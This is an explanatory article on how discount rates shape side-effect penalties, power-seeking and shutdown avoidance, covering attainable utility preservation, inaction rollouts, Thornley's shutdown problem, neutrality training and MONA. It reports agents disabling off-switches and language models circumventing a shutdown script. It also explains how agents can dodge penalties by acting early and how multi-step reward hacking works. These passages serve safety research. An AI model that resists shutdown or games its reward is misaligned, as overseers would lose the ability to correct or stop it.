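In 2020, Turner and colleagues extended attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earns points for making or removing some patterns, and the side effects are disturbances to green cells that its reward ignores. They used one auxiliary goal and dropped SCALE. They compared their agent with one trained without a penalty using PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

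| SafeLife task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

All of these runs used γ = 0.97, at which ten reversible steps can change a rescaled value by up to 0.26. The experimenters varied the strength of the penalty, the number of auxiliary goals and the number of training levels, but not γ. These runs show that the method can work at a rate well below 0.996 in a much larger world, but they did not test whether another rate would have prevented more side effects. At the highest penalty strengths, the agent stopped moving. Without SCALE, raising γ can increase the penalty for a permanent loss, as raising λ does, so a test that varied only γ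 in this setting would mix the two effects.

### Later work, 2022 to 2026

The 2022 paper on agents that learn their goal late also measured how well an agent does after a correction. An agent with attainable utility preservation and one with no penalty each acted for ten steps in the Options and Damage levels. The experimenters then gave both agents a new goal and scored each on the reward its first ten steps had earned under that goal plus the most it could still collect, with a maximum possible score of 250. Across 1,000 random goals, the agent with the penalty did better for 780 in Options and 493 in Damage. Its average lead over all the goals was 15.6 in Options and 1.2 in Damage. A penalty that preserves the agent's options should raise the average score over random goals, and it did so clearly in Options but barely in Damage.

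When the new goal rewarded the original task and punished the side effect, the agent with the penalty led by 472 in Options and 495 in Damage. When the new goal was the opposite, that agent was behind by only 2 and 20, because it had spent its first ten steps without causing the side effect that this goal rewards. Turner and colleagues kept γ at 0.996, as in the 2019 experiments, but computed the auxiliary values exactly. This removed the difficulty of learning those values, which had counted against higher rates in 2019, so repeating the experiment at 0.999 would show how much of the earlier optimum was due to that difficulty.

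More recent papers have changed which differences in value they penalize. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing for one step and averages only the falls in value across its auxiliary goals, so its penalty does not vanish at the crossing point. Loss-only penalties have a known weakness: agents with them disabled the off-switch in the gridworld tests of 2018 and 2019.

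Another approach leaves discounted values out of the measure. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to learn separate skills, each of which should alter only certain features of the world. The penalty is a weighted distance between the starting state and the current state, counting only the features the skill should leave alone. The choice of γ therefore can't affect which of two changes gets the larger penalty in a single comparison. But a change of a given size gets the same penalty whether the agent could undo it in one step or never. In SafeLife, a penalty on differences from the initial state limited side effects better than attainable utility preservation did in two of the tasks without random cells. In the task with random cells, the agent trained with this penalty usually earned no reward.

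*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) makes the opposite choice, a rate of exactly 1. Its agent learns one value function for its task and another for norm violations, which a separate component reports. The paper recommends setting γ to 1 for the violations in worlds that end, either in a final state or after a fixed number of steps, so that a distant but unavoidable violation counts in full. At γ = 0.99, a violation 100 steps ahead would count only 0.37 times as much as an immediate one.

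The argument against discounting broken norms also applies to permanent losses of options, but not to temporary ones. Someone has already classed a broken norm as bad, so there is no reason to count it for less because it comes later. A penalty on lost options doesn't start from a list of bad events, and at γ = 1 it treats every reversible change as harmless.

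## Power gains that arrive after the penalty's horizon

A penalty and the agent it restrains can use different discount rates. A gain 50 steps away keeps 0.5 per cent of its weight at γ = 0.9 and 61 per cent at γ = 0.99. An agent that plans with γ = 0.99 may therefore work towards a gain that barely affects a penalty computed with γ = 0.9.

Suppose a robot is in a closed room. It can do nothing, or press a button that permanently opens nine other rooms 50 steps later, letting it move freely among all ten. One of the new rooms holds a task reward of 0.5, which the robot can collect once. At γ = 0.99, that reward is worth about 0.30 to the robot now.

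The designers use attainable utility preservation with the default strength of λ = 0.67 and random auxiliary goals. Pressing the button raises what the robot can attain for an average goal from ½ to 10/11 per step, starting 50 steps later. The ratio of PENALTY to SCALE is 0.818γₚ⁵⁰, where γₚ is the penalty's discount rate. Multiplied by λ, this ratio reduces the robot's reward for pressing the button by 0.33 at γₚ = 0.99, so the robot leaves the button alone. At γₚ = 0.9 the reduction is 0.003, about a hundredth of the reward's value, and the robot presses the button. It switches from pressing the button to leaving it alone when γₚ rises above about 0.988.

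Raising λ is a poor substitute for raising γₚ. At γₚ = 0.9, λ would have to be about 72 to deter the robot. The penalty for a single step from one open room to the next would then be about 2.6, over five times the reward, so the robot would hardly move.

### Gains that arrive whatever the agent does

The robot in this example is penalized only once because attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing at that step. After the robot has pressed the button, the rooms will open even if it does nothing more, so the comparison shows no difference at step 10, at step 49 or when the doors open. If the robot had to walk 50 steps to reach the rooms, the penalties would add up, because each step would raise what it could attain compared with standing still. The comparison mainly misses gains that follow from a single early action without further effort.

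Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem with a loss instead of a gain. An agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase breaks when it reaches the end. Right after the action, the vase is still intact. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent is never penalized for it.

In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will be switched off unless it disables the off-switch on its first or second step. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. With γ = 0.99, disabling the switch on the second step incurs a penalty of about 99 before scaling, because doing nothing then leads to shutdown. Turner and colleagues put the penalty for disabling it on the first step at 1. By their own definition of the reward it should arguably be 0, since an agent that waits one step and then disables the switch is never off.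 Either way, the agent can avoid nearly all of the penalty by acting early.

Using a baseline of never having acted would penalize the robot's gain in power by about 0.55 at every step once the doors were open. But this baseline led agents to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

### Comparing whole courses of inaction

An *inaction rollout* is a simulation of what would happen if the agent did nothing from a given state on. To judge an action, the agent runs one rollout from the state the action leads to and another from the state it would be in without the action, and compares the two futures. In the vase example, the vase breaks in one future and not in the other.

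Krakovna and colleagues compare the two futures at every step. If V(s) is the value of a state for one goal, or the reachability of one particular state from it, the *rollout value* is

(1−γ) · [ V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + … ]

where s₀ is the state in which the rollout starts and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow if the agent does nothing. The penalty is based on the difference between the two rollout values. In a deterministic world, a program can compute the sum step by step, as (1−γ) times the value of the present state plus γ times the rollout value of the next one. (The printed version multiplies both parts by 1−γ, which doesn't match the definition.)

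Suppose the vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, and the agent could rescue it until then. Suppose also that half of all states have an intact vase. With undiscounted reachability, the agent loses access to no states in s₀ or s₁, but it can't reach half of all states from s₂ onwards. The penalty is ½γ², or 0.49 at γ = 0.99, compared with zero without the rollouts.

Rollouts can also make up for a penalty's short horizon. If the robot computes auxiliary values at 0.9 but weights the steps of the rollout at 0.99, the penalty for pressing the button is 0.36, which is enough to deter it. If both rates are 0.9, the penalty is only 0.017. The planning agents of Turner and colleagues compare the two futures only at step 9. With auxiliary values computed at 0.9, that comparison gives a penalty of 0.007, because the doors are still 41 steps from opening. A power gain can therefore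 arrive after the rollout's horizon too.

Longer rollouts need more computation and a better model of the world. To cover 99 per cent of the weight at γ = 0.99, the agent must simulate 459 steps of each of the two futures for every action it considers. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent a perfect model of what happens when it does nothing. Their step-by-step method also assumes a deterministic world, so they could not use it on Survival, the off-switch level.

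Doing nothing is also a strange thing to simulate in some situations. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that works for every task.

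### Changing the penalty's discount rate

Designers could also try to fix the mismatch by changing the penalty's discount rate. The table gives the penalty for pressing the button when the rooms stay open permanently, and when they close after 1,000 steps and leave the robot back in its original room. The reward is worth 0.30 to the robot in both cases.

| Penalty's discount rate | Rooms stay open | Rooms close after 1,000 steps |
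|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.99, the same as the robot's | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The larger of the penalties at 0.9 and 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| No discounting (the limit as γₚ approaches 1) | 0.55 | 0 |

If the penalty has the same discount rate as the agent, the delay cancels out. A longer wait for the doors to open shrinks the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so the robot presses the button only if the reward is above 0.55, whether the delay is 5 steps or 500. But to match the rates, the designers have to know how the agent actually trades off sooner and later rewards, and the γ in its training settings may be a poor guide to that.

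Equal discount rates also do little to prevent late damage that the agent causes only as a side effect. Suppose a robot with γ = 0.9 has ten connected rooms, and taking a shortcut in its work will permanently lock five of them 50 steps later. The penalty is about 0.0003, so a saving worth 0.001 is enough to justify the shortcut. The designers lose the use of those rooms, even though locking them doesn't benefit the robot.

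Another option is to compute the penalty at several rates and use the largest result. This requires SCALE, because without it the highest rate would nearly always produce the largest number. The penalty deters the robot from pressing the button, but it overreacts to temporary changes as much as its lowest rate does. If the set includes 0.9, a robot minimizing the largest penalty would still lock five of ten rooms for good rather than be away for ten steps, just as it would with 0.9 alone. Gains that are far enough away also still disappear, even at the set's highest rate. At 0.999, a gain 5,000 steps away keeps only 0.7 per cent of its weight.

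An undiscounted penalty has no such limit. The penalty for pressing the button is 0.55 however late the doors open, provided they stay open. This may be too strict, since a change a million steps away, which no model could reliably predict, is penalized as much as one that happens tomorrow. The penalty is also too lenient on temporary changes. If the doors close after 1,000 steps, the long-run average reward is the same as if they had never opened, so the robot can collect its reward without a penalty. At γ = 0.99, those 1,000 steps account for nearly all the weight the robot gives to the time after the doors open.

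Undiscounted relative reachability treats the temporary rooms differently because it depends only on whether the agent could ever reach a state. The version that counts only losses doesn't penalize the new rooms, while the version that also counts gains applies the same penalty whether they are open for one step or forever.

### A short-sighted agent

Designers could shorten the agent's horizon instead of extending the penalty's. An agent with γ = 0.9 would value the reward behind the doors at 0.003 and have little reason to press the button.

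Turner and colleagues prove a limiting case of this for deterministic worlds in which every state's reward comes from the same distribution. At γ = 0, the agent moves to the next state with the highest reward. Each next state is equally likely to have it, so none is the best choice for more goals than any other. If the agent has two next states and one is shutdown, shutdown is the best choice for half of all goals. If it has five and only one is shutdown, the agent still goes somewhere else for four goals in five.

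For farsighted agents, Turner and colleagues use a small grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, with 11 states where the agent can stay. As γ approaches 1, the agent settles in the best state it can reach, and each of the 11 is best for an equal share of goals. The agent therefore avoids any given state under 10/11 of goals. If that state represents shutdown, and the agent will end up there unless it takes some preventive action, then taking that action is optimal for 10/11 of goals, however complicated it is.

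A variation on this example shows what happens between the two extremes. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown and stay there, or go through one or more forced steps and then choose among ten other stay states. With uniform random rewards and ℓ forced steps, the agent carries on for a fraction ½ + 0.409γ^ℓ of goals.

| γ | Ten options after 1 forced step | Ten options after 50 forced steps |
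|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 75% |
| close to 1 | 91% | 91% |

Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 removes nearly all of the tendency to avoid shutdown when the options are 50 steps away, but very little of it when they are one step away. In the one-step case, γ would have to be about 0.24, an effective horizon of 1.3 steps, to bring the share down to 60 per cent.

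These shares are over random goals, and critics doubt that they tell us much about real agents. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that Turner's results concern avoiding shutdown rather than pursuing catastrophic goals, that feasible technical solutions might remove the problem, and that facts about most rearrangements of an agent's values reveal little about how that agent will behave. If the last objection is right, the 10/11 share is weak evidence that a real farsighted agent would resist shutdown, and the equal shares at γ = 0 are equally weak evidence that a real short-sighted agent would not.

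### Patience and the price of staying on

Elliott Thornley, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes an argument that doesn't rely on random goals. His *shutdown problem* is to design agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He argues that patience, which makes an agent useful, also makes it willing to give something up to influence whether someone presses the button.

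The argument starts with an agent whose preferences are *complete*. For any two courses of events, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, even if it is shut down at different times in each. Its preferences are also consistent, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Thornley calls an agent patient if it will accept a small loss now for a large enough gain later.

Suppose such an agent prefers carrying on to being shut down. Because it is patient, it would accept a loss now for some larger later gain. It therefore prefers "lose a little now, carry on and gain more later" to "lose nothing now and be shut down", so it will accept a loss to prevent the shutdown. If it prefers shutdown to carrying on, the same reasoning shows that it will accept a loss to cause the shutdown. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow. The more patient the agent is, the smaller the later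 gain has to be, and the larger the loss it will accept.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. To be of much use, it should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. But an agent with that preference would also give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101.

Suppose an agent discovers ten facts at every step for as long as it runs and discounts exponentially, so that each step of delay multiplies a fact's value by γ. To avoid being shut down before the next step, it would give up to 10γ/(1−γ) facts now. That is 10 facts at γ = 0.5, 90 at γ = 0.9 and 990 at γ = 0.99.

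Thornley finds the idea of training impatient agents promising, but he thinks every degree of impatience has a drawback. An agent with no patience would act only for the next step and be nearly useless, while an agent with any patience would have some reason to interfere with the button. The approach depends on whether people can ensure that interfering always makes the agent lose more than it is willing to give up. For the fact-finding agent at γ = 0.9, the loss would have to be more than 90 facts, or nine steps' work.

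*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) questions how much arguments of this kind show. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it picks up on a walk, other things being equal, but prefers to drop it when asked. An agent could likewise prefer to carry on working in general but prefer to stop when told to. Thornley replies to proposals of this sort that nobody can yet check whether an aversion to interfering with the button is general and strong enough, and that a patient agent will give up more to find a way round that aversion.

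Experiments with language models suggest that a long horizon isn't necessary for resisting shutdown. Thorstad describes a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got round the script in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. They stood to lose only a few more problems, so even a short-sighted agent could have had a reason to resist. Telling the models to comply reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in a separate test on three leading models by also explaining how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that clear instructions matter, and that the results are weak evidence about what agents would do in a catastrophe.

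### Neutrality about the length of a run

Thornley's own proposal keeps the agent patient but drops the assumption that its preferences are complete. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Such an agent would rather find 101 facts than 50 in a two-step run, but has no preference between finding 50 facts in one step and 101 in two. The argument about giving something up to avoid shutdown therefore doesn't apply to it.

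They count an agent as having no preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. The training therefore has to reward random choices of run length. An agent plays the same small gridworld 64 times in a row and cannot tell the runs apart. In run number i, the program multiplies the agent's reward by 0.9 to the power

N − (i−1)/k

where N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the present length and k is the number of lengths available. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the longer one in both of the first two runs. In the third run the multiplier is 0.9 for the longer length and 1.11 for the shorter. The agent would do well to alternate, but it doesn't know which run it is in, so the best it can do is to choose each length half the time. The program also divides the reward by the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length.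 Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under this scheme chooses evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible within each.

In the main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Agents trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time. Agents trained with the new reward pressed it about half the time, and took the 3 when they pressed it and the 2 when they didn't.

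| Average of ten agents | Ordinary reward | Reward for neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality (1 is an even choice between the lengths) | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Usefulness (share of the available coin value collected) | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Both groups used γ = 0.95 for coins within a run, so the neutral agents still preferred to collect a coin sooner. An ordinary agent would also leave the button alone if it were impatient enough. If the coin worth 3 came four steps later than the coin worth 2, the agent would prefer the short run at any γ below 0.904. But unlike a neutral agent, it might then give up reward to end the run sooner.

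Dividing by the most an agent could collect is a weak point, because designers of a more capable agent may not know that number. Thornley and colleagues tested this by leaving out the division and varying the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the varied coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. But an agent that chooses one length 89 per cent of the time scores 0.5, so that score is not very neutral.

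Choosing run lengths at random in a gridworld is also very different from accepting shutdown in the real world. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that chose run lengths at random but resisted shutdown to a person who decides to settle something by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. They expect training to remove such self-defeating behaviour, but call their more detailed argument somewhat speculative. It assumes, among other things, that resisting shutdown always has some downside for the agent.

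They also report that neutral agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as ordinary ones, and take this as some evidence that making an agent easy to shut down has only a small drawback. Thorstad argues that solutions of this kind greatly reduce performance. Part of the disagreement comes from the measure of usefulness, which compares what an agent collects only with what it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. In the main example, a perfectly neutral agent collects coins worth 2.5 on average and an ordinary agent collects coins worth 3, yet both can score 1 for usefulness.

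*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026) extends the method to neural networks and language models. In gridworlds they hadn't trained on, agents trained with the standard algorithms PPO and A2C were 11 per cent and 18 per cent (now revised to 17) more useful than ordinary agents. A language model scored close to the maximum for neutrality. In an update on 7 October 2026, the researchers said that some of the language-model results were partly due to the order in which they listed the options. They reran those experiments with larger models and a random order, and report that the models are neutral and useful in new situations.

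### Foresight from an overseer

*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes training an agent only on the immediate reward for each action, as if γ were 0. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how good the action looks for the longer term, so the agent learns to plan ahead only to the extent that the overseer does.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent takes a harmless-looking step now so that it can exploit a flaw in its reward later. The later reward reinforces the earlier step in ordinary training, but under MONA it doesn't count towards that step. The overseer must decide whether to approve an action before seeing how it turns out, since using real results would bring the problem back.

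The reward behind the doors would not directly affect whether the robot learned to press the button. That would depend on the overseer, who might well approve, since nine more rooms are useful for many purposes. Turner's result for γ = 0 does not rule this out, because it assumes that every state's reward comes from the same distribution. An overseer who values future options gives higher rewards to the actions that create them, so the agent can still learn to seek power, at whatever horizon the overseer has in mind.

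A step can also be long. *MONA* defines a step as lasting until the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to, so a single step might contain a complete plan for the next 50 moves. Training would then reward the plan as a whole, and an overseer would have to spot any late gain in power by reading it. *MONA* acknowledges that very long or consequential steps are very hard to evaluate.
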